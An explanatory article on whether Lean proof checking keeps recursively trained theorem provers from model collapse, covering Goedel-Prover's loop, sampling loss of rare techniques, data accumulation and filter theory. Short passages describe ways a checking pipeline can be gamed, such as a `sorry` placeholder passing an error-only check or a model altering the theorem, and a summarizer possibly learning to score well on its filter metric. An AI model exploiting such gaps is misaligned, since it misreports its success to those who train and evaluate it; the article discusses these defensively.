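# Can machine-checked verification keep recursively generated training data from degrading?

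## The training loop, the proof checker and the argument to be tested

Recursive training means training each generation of a machine-learning model on data that earlier generations produced. Developers of language models do it because good human-written text is finite, and some kinds, such as proofs in advanced mathematics, have always been scarce. Producing synthetic data, which is data generated by a model, requires little beyond computing time. But repeated training on such data can cause model collapse, in which a model degrades by accumulating errors or losing the rarer patterns in the original material.

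One common remedy is a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects a model's output before it is used for training. A verifier can be a person, a second model or a set of software tests. In mathematics it can be a proof checker, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. Much current AI research uses a proof checker named Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. Formal mathematics is about the most favourable setting for this remedy, because a proof checker's verdict does not depend on taste or plausibility.

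### One pass through the loop

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for every round of such a loop. The system it describes is a prover, a model that writes proofs. Newer provers exist, but this one's procedure is easy to follow.

The team started with a pool of theorem statements written in Lean. An existing prover wrote 16 candidate proofs for each statement, and Lean checked them all. If any passed, the team kept one of them at random. They trained a new prover on the kept proofs, had it write 16 new candidates per statement, added the newly accepted proofs to the collection and trained again. The pool eventually grew to 1.78 million statements. At that size, each round produced about 28 million candidate proofs, which took six hours to write on 64 GPUs and ten hours to check on 8,000 CPUs, or roughly ten CPU-seconds per check.

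Each new prover started from the same base model, so one generation influenced the next only through the data. Old proofs stayed in the collection when new ones were added. Over the rounds, the number of statements with an accepted proof rose from 20,600 to 30,300 in the Lean Workbook, a fixed set of 140,000 statements. Because this count is cumulative, it cannot fall, so the rise does not by itself show that the prover had not degraded. Showing that requires testing the prover on problems outside its training data.

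### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from Lean's textbook:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement, a theorem written in the checker's language. The theorem is that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" can be turned into a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof. A proof of "q and p" is a pair, with a proof of q first and a proof of p second. The expression `h.right` extracts the proof of q from h, and `h.left` extracts the proof of p.

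Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does not return text. If a model had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩` instead, Lean would have rejected it because that pair has the type "p and q", even though the theorem is true and the pair looks almost the same as the correct proof.

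People seldom write longer proofs in this bare style. They use tactics, commands that break a goal into simpler goals or search for a way to finish it. Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust them, because a tactic must produce an expression in Lean's small core language. That expression is then checked by the kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel's developers keep it small on purpose. According to the guide's chapter *What is the kernel?*, it is small enough that outsiders can write their own version and check Lean's proofs independently.

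The kernel's verdict concerns one proof and one formal statement, and a training loop involves a good deal more than that. Lin and colleagues give an example from miniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition mathematics. The informal problem reads: "Show that for any natural number n, 7 does not divide 2ⁿ + 1." The formal statement is:

```lean
theorem imo_1964_p1_2 (n : ℕ) : ¬ 7 ∣ 2 ^ n + 1 := by sorry
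```

A person or a model has to translate the English into that line. Researchers call this autoformalization when a model does it. The prover then replaces the last word of the line with a proof. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the English sentence. A layer of scripts and settings around the kernel extracts the proof from the model's answer, runs Lean, reads the result and turns it into a reward or a score. The kernel and this layer make up the checking pipeline. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the "trust boundary" is at the kernel, which is the only point that gives mathematical certainty, and the translation before it and the scoring after it need validation by other means.

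The word `sorry` in the example is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Mathematicians can use it to sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later, and dataset builders can use it to store theorems that have no proof yet. It relies on an axiom that, according to Lean's *Axioms*, "can be used to prove anything". Lean compiles `theorem t : 2 = 5 := by sorry` with a warning but no error, so a script that looked only for errors would record a success.

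Competent pipelines therefore search for the placeholder. The pipeline in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) rejects any answer containing `sorry` or its equivalent, `admit`. It also extracts the proof from the model's answer and attaches it to the original formal statement, so that a model cannot pass by changing the theorem. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes a `sorry` in an earlier lemma.

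### Learning from the verdicts

*Goedel-Prover* uses expert iteration, a loop in which a model attempts problems and then trains on its accepted solutions. Lin and colleagues credit Polu and colleagues with first applying it to theorem proving.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward outputs that receive reward. Developers had commonly used a second, trained model to assign the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a fixed function that gives a set reward for a verifiably correct output and none otherwise. The function can be a proof checker such as Lean, which examines every step, but in much RLVR work it only compares the final answer with a known one. A lucky guess then receives as much reward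 as a rigorous derivation, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

Expert iteration discards rejected proofs, while RLVR also trains on them. When Lin and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their finished prover, an accepted proof earned +8 and a failed one −8, which pushed the model away from the failed proofs. Some of the failures were proofs on which Lean ran out of time, so a rejection does not establish that a proof was wrong. The team got its best results by penalizing these timeouts like other failures. *Compile to Compress* (2026) also uses rejected proofs, pairing a prover's failed attempts with correct solutions to the same problems to train the prover to repair its own mistakes.

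Researchers usually report a prover's skill as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is accepted. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k from a sample of attempts. Suppose a prover makes four attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts one. The four attempts form six pairs, and three of them include the accepted proof, so the estimate of pass@2 is 3/6, or 50%.

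The general formula, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts, c the number accepted, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the first formula instead gives 43.75%, and the 2021 paper shows that this method consistently underestimates. The general formula still relies on the attempts being independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

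A benchmark score averages this figure over all the problems. Goedel-Prover scored 57.6% on miniF2F at k = 32, compared with 50.0% for the earlier prover whose proofs had started the loop. Goedel-Prover's score rose to 62.7% at k = 3,200. The choice of k matters for judging degradation because a score at k = 1 reflects how reliably a model solves problems, while a score with k in the thousands is closer to measuring how many problems it can solve at all, and one can change without the other.

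### The argument in five premises

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Model Collapse* that both people and machines can tell good examples from bad more easily than they can produce good ones, so they propose verification as a way to prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* concludes from a theoretical analysis that with an external verifier, such as a human or a better model, retraining on synthetic data "will not cause model collapse". An article in the publication Transformer, *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, reports that AI companies avoid collapse by checking their synthetic data before training.

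Hopes are higher for mathematics. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) argue that formal systems address both the scarcity of training data and the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false reasoning. They compare formal mathematics with chess and Go, where fixed rules let a program learn from its own play, but add that mathematics can be much harder because it has infinitely many configurations and moves. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further, arguing that self-generated data is unlimited as long as it can be trusted, and that developers lack trustworthy reward rather than text. Its main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 after training on millions of autoformalized problems, with Lean's kernel checking its proofs.

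None of these works sets the argument out step by step. Applied to a loop with a proof checker in it, it needs five premises:

1. Degradation under recursive training comes from wrong examples entering the data.
2. Removing the wrong examples is enough to stop it.
3. The accepted examples go on covering what the model should be able to do.
4. Whatever the checking pipeline accepts is a real proof of its formal statement.
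5. Whatever the pipeline proves in this way is what somebody wanted proved.

If one of them is false, checked training might still turn out well for another reason, but this argument would no longer show that it would.

The argument includes Premise 1 because a checker acts only on errors. If a prover wrote only correct proofs but used some rare technique a little less often in each generation, the checker would reject nothing and the technique would still fade.

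Premise 2 has to be stated separately because filtering may not fix the damage even if errors cause it. A filter only removes examples. Each new model learns imperfectly from a finite sample and makes new mistakes, so the filter has to remove errors as fast as models introduce them in every round, and the remaining data has to be good enough to learn from.

Premise 3 concerns coverage, meaning how much of the wanted range of problems and solution routes a model still reaches. By the last round that Lin and colleagues list, about 928,000 of their 1.64 million machine-translated statements had an accepted proof. The other 700,000 or so were false, too hard or too slow to check, and supplied no proofs to learn from. Because only one proof was kept per statement, chance determined whether an unusual solution route was kept. The kernel does not help preserve such routes, since it treats any two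 proofs of the same proposition as equal. Liu's *Model Collapse Despite Ground-Truth Verification* generalizes the point. If a kind of task never reaches the checker, two models can have identical checking records even if only one of them can handle it.

The remaining two premises connect the checker's verdict to the word "wrong" in premises 1 and 2. *Compile to Compress* relies on premise 4 when it calls its data pipeline "hallucination-free" because Lean validated all the corrected solutions. But the premise covers the whole pipeline, and the kernel is only one part of it. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For proofs that may be malicious, it recommends a separate tool, comparator, which compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and can run several independently written kernels.

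Even a flawless pipeline would not establish premise 5. According to the same manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. The difference between what a formal statement says and what its author wanted is called the specification gap, and because of it a theorem that mistranslates its source can still have a valid proof. *Goedel-Prover* guarded against this by having another language model compare each translation with the original problem four times, and dropped any translation judged appropriate fewer than two times. Lean checked only that the translations compiled, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

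## How unchecked recursive training loses information

Premise 1 is that wrong examples cause degradation. Experiments without a verifier are a good test of this, because errors can build up unchecked and researchers can see what else goes wrong at the same time.

The term "model collapse" dates from a 2023 preprint that became an article in *Nature* the following year. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process up to a ninth generation.

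The study measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it was fine-tuned on real articles. The generations trained only on synthetic text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation without original data, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

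In these runs, later models wrote more and more text that the original model rated as highly likely, so unusual text became scarcer. They also wrote some text that the original model would never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the worse perplexity. The models generated text with beam search, which favours the likeliest continuations, and this probably caused some of the loss of unusual text.

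Experiments with image generators separated realism from variety more clearly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained one kind of generator on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits, then trained each new generation from scratch on the previous one's images. They scored precision (how realistic the images were) separately from recall (how much of the variety of real images they covered). When they sampled from the models without favoring any images, both scores fell. Faint cross-hatching in the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

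The team then repeated the runs with a common setting that keeps samples close to a model's most typical output. Precision rose, but recall fell faster than before. The digits stayed legible but became less varied, until the model produced little more than one version of each. A checker that looked for illegible digits would have rejected almost nothing in these runs, even though they lost variety fastest.

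### How sampling alone loses a pattern

Training on a finite sample can lose rare patterns even when the model isn't faulty. Suppose a fraction q of a model's outputs use a particular proof technique. The probability that none of n independent samples use it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If none do, a model that learns only the frequencies in those samples will give the technique a probability of zero, and later generations trained the same way cannot recover it.

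Suppose three proofs in a collection of 1,000 use a particular technique, and a model that has learned these frequencies exactly writes 1,000 new proofs. The chance that none of them uses the technique is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. More often, the technique appears a different number of times, perhaps two or five, and the next generation starts from that count.

Each occurrence of the technique leaves one copy in the next generation on average, and leaves none with a probability of about 37%, or 1/e. Let dₖ be the chance that an occurrence has no descendants after k generations, with d₁ ≈ 1/e. An occurrence's line dies out only if the lines from all its copies do, which gives dₖ₊₁ ≈ e^(dₖ − 1). The technique is lost once every line has died out, so the chance of losing it within k generations is dₖ³ if it starts with three occurrences and dₖ³⁰ if it starts with thirty.

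| Generations | Chance of loss, 3 original occurrences | Chance of loss, 30 original occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | nearly 0 |
| 3 | 25% | nearly 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 83% | 15% |
| 100 | 94% | 56% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word occurring c times in the original data is still present after k generations of this process with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). The bound depends only on c/k, so the time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count.

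If the process runs long enough with a fixed n, only one pattern survives. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved this in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* for a simple language model that predicts the next token in a given context. A token's chance of surviving equals its original share, so a token with share q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. They also found that the chance that two random draws differ, a measure of variety, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, so it halves in about 690 generations when n = 1,000.

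The process has no bias against rare tokens. Averaged over many runs, each token's share stays the same, because the few runs in which a rare token takes over balance the many in which it vanishes. But a developer has only one run, and in that run a rare token will probably vanish.

Continuous data behave similarly. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to n samples drawn from the previous generation's curve. Suresh and colleagues show that the curve's standard deviation falls to practically zero after roughly n generations, even when the variance estimate is correct on average. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance, and such losses compound over many generations.

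*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that in nearly every run of a similar process, the variance shrinks toward zero. In a few runs, the variance grows so much that the average squared error increases without limit. The average error alone is therefore misleading, because the usual outcome is a loss of variety.

These derivations don't depend on whether the samples are correct. Even if all 1,000 proofs in the example were valid in every generation, the technique would disappear at the same rate. Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim about recursive training.

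How much sampling loss matters in practice depends on scale. Suresh and colleagues note that with large samples and near-optimal estimation, common words and phrases would take a very large number of generations to disappear. Over a few generations, only patterns with a handful of examples are at risk. Seddik and colleagues add that even in a large dataset, a model may see very few samples for any one context.

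Neural networks also do more than copy frequencies. Their output layer usually gives every token a probability above zero, and a network may reconstruct an unseen technique from related ones. If each generation restarts from the same pretrained model, as in *Goedel-Prover*, a technique missing from the latest data may still be available from pretraining. *SIGMA* (2026) treats restarting and inheriting the previous generation's weights as separate experimental conditions, because changes in the weights can accumulate only when they are inherited. The table above therefore describes a model whose only source of information is the last dataset.

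### Errors that build up

Premise 1 is right about part of the problem. Besides finite sampling, Shumailov and colleagues name two ways a model can go wrong even with unlimited data. The model may be too simple to represent the real distribution, or the training procedure may fit it poorly. Their example of the first is a single bell curve fitted to data that form two clusters. The curve can assign substantial probability to the gap between the clusters, where there may be hardly any real data, and the next generation then trains on samples from the gap as if they were real.

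Sampling can also push a model away from the truth without narrowing its output. Xu and colleagues consider a loop that estimates the mean of a bell curve whose spread stays fixed. Nothing corrects the estimate, so it drifts at random. Each generation of n samples adds 1/n to the expected squared error, which reaches T/n after T generations.

More complicated generators have more sources of error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four in diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. It isolates one and shows that it alone is enough to move successive generations further and further from the real data.

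In a loop that trains a theorem prover, an invalid proof would be the equivalent of a sample from the gap, and a proof checker can catch it. Wandering is harder to classify, because a prover could drift toward long proofs or toward one area of mathematics while every proof remained valid.

### When more data stops helping

Degradation can also mean that a model stops improving. Test error normally falls as a power of the number of training examples, a relationship called a scaling law. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) derives how synthetic data changes this law.

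The simplest case is a learner that memorizes. It answers a question correctly if the question appeared in its training data and fails otherwise. Question i appears with probability proportional to i^(−β), where β > 1, so a few questions are common and most are rare. After training on T real examples, the learner's error is roughly T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β.

If the T training examples come from an earlier model that learned from T₀ real examples, questions missing from those T₀ examples will never come up. The error becomes roughly T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), and increasing T does not reduce the second term.

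With β = 3/2, a value Dohmatob and colleagues use in their illustrations, c is 1/3. Ignoring constant factors, a learner trained on a billion real examples has an error of about 0.001. If it is instead trained on a billion synthetic examples from a model trained on only a million real ones, the error is about 0.011. Each further generation trained on a million examples adds another 0.01.

All the answers in this example are correct, so a checker would again have had nothing to reject. The learner fails on rare questions because nobody asked them during training.

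Dohmatob and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. A second transformer, trained on the output of one that had seen 300,000 examples, stopped improving with more data and failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on clean data had learned. Scaling also got worse when they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on text from earlier generations.

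In their theory, mixing any fixed share of real data into the memorizing learner's training data eventually ends the plateau, and error starts falling again. The plateau lasts longer when the share is smaller, and is ten times as long at 1% real data as at 10%.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

Many of the most alarming results come from loops in which each new dataset replaces the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers rarely discard their old data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new dataset of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one set of runs and were added to them in the other.

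Test loss rose over successive generations under replacement, for every model size and sampling setting, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Since accumulation also gives later models more data, the team ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra data cannot explain the whole benefit.

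A simple linear model shows why the original data make such a difference. Each refit adds some random error. If new data replace the old, every generation adds as much squared error as the first, so the total after 1,000 generations is 1,000 times the first generation's error. If the dataset is fully synthetic but grows by the original amount each time, generation i adds about 1/i as much, and the total after 1,000 generations is about 7.5 times the first generation's error and still rising slowly. If new data are added to the old, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total stays below about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

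Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the last result from linear models to a broad family of standard statistical models. A loop without any real data can also keep its average error bounded, but Xu and colleagues show that its datasets must grow faster than linearly. In their example of estimating a mean, doubling the dataset every generation limits the squared error to 2/n, compared with 1/n from the real data alone, but after twenty doublings the dataset would be about a million times its original size.

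Accumulation keeps rare patterns from disappearing from the dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep producing them. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on 200,000 pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in test error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

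*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) gives conditions under which accumulating data is enough to prevent collapse. It studies maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the model that makes the training data most probable. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters changes its probabilities only by a limited amount. Under this and some standard regularity conditions, every generation stays close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The required size of each generated dataset grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

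Without smoothness, keeping the real data may not help. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the first generation is almost perfect but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, however large the sample. The real data all lie between 0 and 1. The first model gives values between 2 and 3 a probability on the order of 1/n, so there is a fair chance that one of its n samples falls there. Some of the available models have an extremely narrow spike at such a point. The spike makes the stray sample so probable that the next fit produces a model with that spike, along with other changes that take it far from the truth.

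They call their constructions artificial and expect neural networks to satisfy most of the conditions, at least approximately. Premise 1 describes this failure well, because the failure begins with a single impossible value and a verifier that removed that value would have prevented it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally fails to prevent degradation unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. This is compatible with Barzilai and Shamir's result because the two analyses concern different situations. *Strong Model Collapse* examines a single round of training in which some of the labels come from a source that differs from the real one, and more data from that source cannot correct its bias. In an accumulating loop that meets Barzilai and Shamir's conditions, the synthetic data come from models already close to the truth.

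*Goedel-Prover* used a growing collection of proofs, which is closer to accumulation than to replacement. But accumulation can preserve only what the first dataset contains, so keeping the first proofs could not preserve a technique that the prover that supplied them never used.

### Disagreements about what collapse means

Some of the dispute over whether collapse is avoidable is about what "collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. Three concern a model's average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit. A fourth is a change in the scaling law. The other four describe changes in what the model produces: its variance shrinks toward zero, distinct groups in the data vanish or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model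 generates things the real data would never contain.

Only the definition based on the appearance of such hallucinated data requires examples to be wrong. A model can lose variance and rare cases while everything it produces is correct, as the sampling example shows. The definitions based on average error do not specify the cause.

Two teams even drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues ran a version of their face experiment that kept a fixed set of real photographs in the training data. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Because the error had risen, they thought the real data had only delayed degradation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the graph showed that accumulation avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

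The 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues also shifts between definitions. It defines collapse first as the loss of rare cases and later as the merging of distinct groups. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues note that in one of its language-model experiments, test perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The preprint calls this collapse because later models produced sequences that the original would never have written. Its theorem about bell curves uses yet another sense of collapse, in which the distance from the original curve grows without limit. This growth comes from the wandering mean, since the vanishing spread contributes only a bounded amount.

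Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on unrealistic set-ups, especially deleting all earlier data after each generation, but they still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat. That seems a fair reading of the experiments, since accumulation did well on average test loss and its weakest result was that the faces lost small details.

Some papers define stricter standards than a bounded error. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) says that a method mitigates degradation if the error levels off, and prevents it only if later generations are at least as good as the first. It reports that no closed loop had yet prevented degradation without outside information, such as fresh real data or a verifier. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly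 larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could improve in every generation and still count as collapsed by this definition. The comparison with natural data is hardly possible for theorem provers, because people have written far fewer formal proofs than the synthetic collections contain.

By late 2026, researchers were mostly asking which conditions make a loop stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work by saying that "collapse is not determined by recursion alone". It says collapse also depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that remains and the growth of the training set, and cites Barzilai and Shamir for the point that accumulation works only under certain conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a loop stayed stable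 throughout with 90% fresh real data in each generation, which is more than most developers who need synthetic data could supply.

The proofs that collapse is inevitable assume that the dataset stays the same size, and the results on accumulation show that a large synthetic share can be harmless under the right conditions. Xie and Hu (2026) make stronger claims in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, where they say that collapse is inevitable without real data and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it.

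Their practical advice fits the evidence better. They recommend watching whether the most frequent tokens become more probable, whether the number of distinct phrases falls, and whether performance on rare cases gets worse, which tends to happen early. A proof checker's acceptance rate would not show any of these changes.

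## What a verifier adds in theory

Premise 2, that removing wrong examples is enough to stop degradation, can hold at most for the damage caused by errors, because rare patterns can disappear even from error-free data. Several theoretical papers show how good a filter must be to stop that damage and what repeated filtering eventually produces.

### How many errors a filter can miss

Feng and colleagues study a simple case in which every question has one of two answers. The questions come from the real distribution, and a model supplies the answers, which are wrong with probability p. A filter keeps each correct answer with probability φ and each wrong answer with probability ψ. A new model, a linear classifier, then trains only on the answers the filter kept. The team calculates how often this classifier agrees with the best possible one as the amount of data grows without limit.

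The new classifier agrees 100% of the time if p is below the breakdown point p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ), and 0% of the time if p is above it.

The formula comes from counting the answers that are kept. Of all the answers, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. Each correct answer moves the classifier toward the truth about as much as each wrong one moves it away, so the overall movement is toward the truth when more correct answers than wrong ones are kept. This happens when (1 − p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to p < p*.

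Suppose a filter keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The breakdown point is 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9) = 0.75. Here is the count for 1,000 answers from a generator just below that point and one just above it:

| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers generated | 300 | 200 |
| Wrong answers generated | 700 | 800 |
| Correct answers kept | 270 | 180 |
| Wrong answers kept | 210 | 240 |
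| Agreement with the best classifier | 100% | 0% |

At p = 0.7, about 44% of the kept answers are wrong, yet the classifier learns the rule perfectly. This works because the theory assumes that any two questions with the same correct answer are about equally similar, so correct answers to some questions can outweigh wrong answers to others. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* argues that the theory treats a model's mistakes as random noise on the labels, whereas real mistakes depend on the question. If a prover always fails at one kind of argument, its successes at another kind don't make up for those failures in the same way. A proof is also not a yes-or-no label, so training on mostly valid proofs would not guarantee that the prover writes valid ones.

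Without a filter, φ and ψ are equal and the breakdown point is 0.5. A perfect checker has ψ = 0, which raises the breakdown point to 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough. The theorem therefore supports premise 2 as far as errors are concerned, and it also shows that a filter can succeed without removing every error.

When ψ = 0, φ has no effect on the breakdown point either. A checker that rejected 99 of every 100 correct answers would still lead to a perfect classifier, although it would need 100 times as many candidates to collect the same amount of data. This result again assumes that the questions are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which correct answers the filter drops. That assumption may not hold for pipelines that reject valid proofs when Lean runs out of time, because the rejected proofs are the ones that are slow to check, and those may be the only proofs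 of some theorems.

With finite data, the transition is less sharp. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a perfect filter made synthetic data as useful as real data. With one weaker filter, the classifier performed best at about 10,000 examples and got worse as more were added.

### Good answers that a model cannot pick out

A filter is useful only if the generator produces some output worth keeping. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. Ordinary software can compute eigenvalues, so they could check every answer. They counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below 1%.

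The model was right 20.2% of the time with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at each step. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. The model often produced a correct answer that its own ratings failed to pick out, so an external checker could improve accuracy considerably.

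The team then used the first transformer as a generator, training new transformers from scratch on its greedy answers to fresh random matrices. Without a filter, even a model trained on ten million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from, did worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy.

They also tried filters that kept every correct answer and a random share of the wrong ones. With ten million examples, the new model overtook the generator when p* was around 0.65, where the filter lets through 54% of the wrong answers. Given the generator's 20.2% accuracy, about two thirds of the filtered training data would still have been wrong.

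The theory puts the threshold where p* equals the generator's error rate. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to that rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, so the match is loose. A likely reason is that many of the "wrong" answers were nearly right. At a tolerance of 2%, the greedy answers were right 66.9% of the time, so even answers that failed the stricter test carried useful information. An invalid proof may also contain useful steps, but Lean's verdict on the whole proof does not measure how close it was to being valid.

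Training a new model also worked better than continuing to train the generator. At the 2% tolerance, a new model trained on a million of the best answers from sets of 50 candidates reached 84%, while further training on such answers raised the generator from 66% to only 74%. *Goedel-Prover* likewise restarts training instead of building on the last prover's weights.

In another experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote summaries of news articles, and a filter kept the one-eighth of them that shared the most words with professionally written summaries. Training on those gave a better model than training on all the professional summaries. But the test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so the model may partly have learned to write summaries that score well on it.

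### Where repeated filtering leads

The breakdown point describes a single round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies many rounds and allows the verifier to be biased. Its model first estimates the coefficients θ* in a linear relationship, y = xᵀθ* + noise, from a limited number of real examples. It then generates new values of y, and the verifier accepts those close enough to xᵀθc. Here θc is the verifier's own set of coefficients, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". The model has access only to the verifier's decisions, not to θc, and each new estimate uses only the latest accepted data.

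The paper splits the expected squared error after one round into three parts. Synthetic variance comes from having a finite number of accepted examples, n₁, and shrinks in proportion to 1/n₁. Verification variance is the part of the first estimate's random error that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the error the filter introduces when θc differs from the truth. A round of training helps if the filter removes more variance than the round adds in bias and sampling error.

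The mechanism is easier to see in the one-dimensional version that the paper uses in its proofs. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 0 and the current estimate is −0.3. The model generates values from a bell curve centred on −0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. The filter keeps the values between −1 and 1, and their average becomes the next estimate. Because the curve is centred below 0, the filter cuts off more of its lower tail than its upper tail, which raises the next estimate to −0.09.

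The table shows what happens over several rounds with very large samples, first for this filter and then for a biased one that keeps values between −0.8 and 1.2.

| Round | No filter | Keeps −1 to 1 | Keeps −0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| Limit | −0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

The biased filter brings the estimate close to the truth in one round, then pulls it past the truth toward the middle of the interval the filter accepts. The final error of 0.2 is still smaller than the original 0.3. If the model had started at −0.1, the same filter would have increased the error.

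Filtering makes the update a contraction, a rule that brings any two starting points closer together each time it is applied. Repeating the update leads to the same fixed point from any starting point. In the example, the fixed point is the middle of the accepted interval. In the regression model it is θc, and the estimate converges to it if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but does not move the fixed point. The loop therefore converges to the true value only if the filter is centred on that value.

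Without a filter, the estimate wanders randomly, and its expected squared error grows by 1/n every round. Contraction also controls this wandering. With either filter in the table, the estimate's average squared distance from the middle of the interval settles below about 0.32/n and stays there, even though the loop discards all its earlier data, including the real data, after every round.

But the filter has to reject values that are too low as well as those that are too high. The paper also proves that if a filter rejects only values above some limit, the estimate falls without bound, because each round trims only the upper tail.

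Lean's verdicts can pull a prover toward valid proofs, but they have no counterpart to the middle of the interval, so they can't restore the mix of techniques once it has shifted. Time limits resemble the one-sided filter because they remove only slow proofs. By analogy, a prover trained under a time limit could drift toward quick proofs, although it would presumably stop well short of the endless drift in the theorem.

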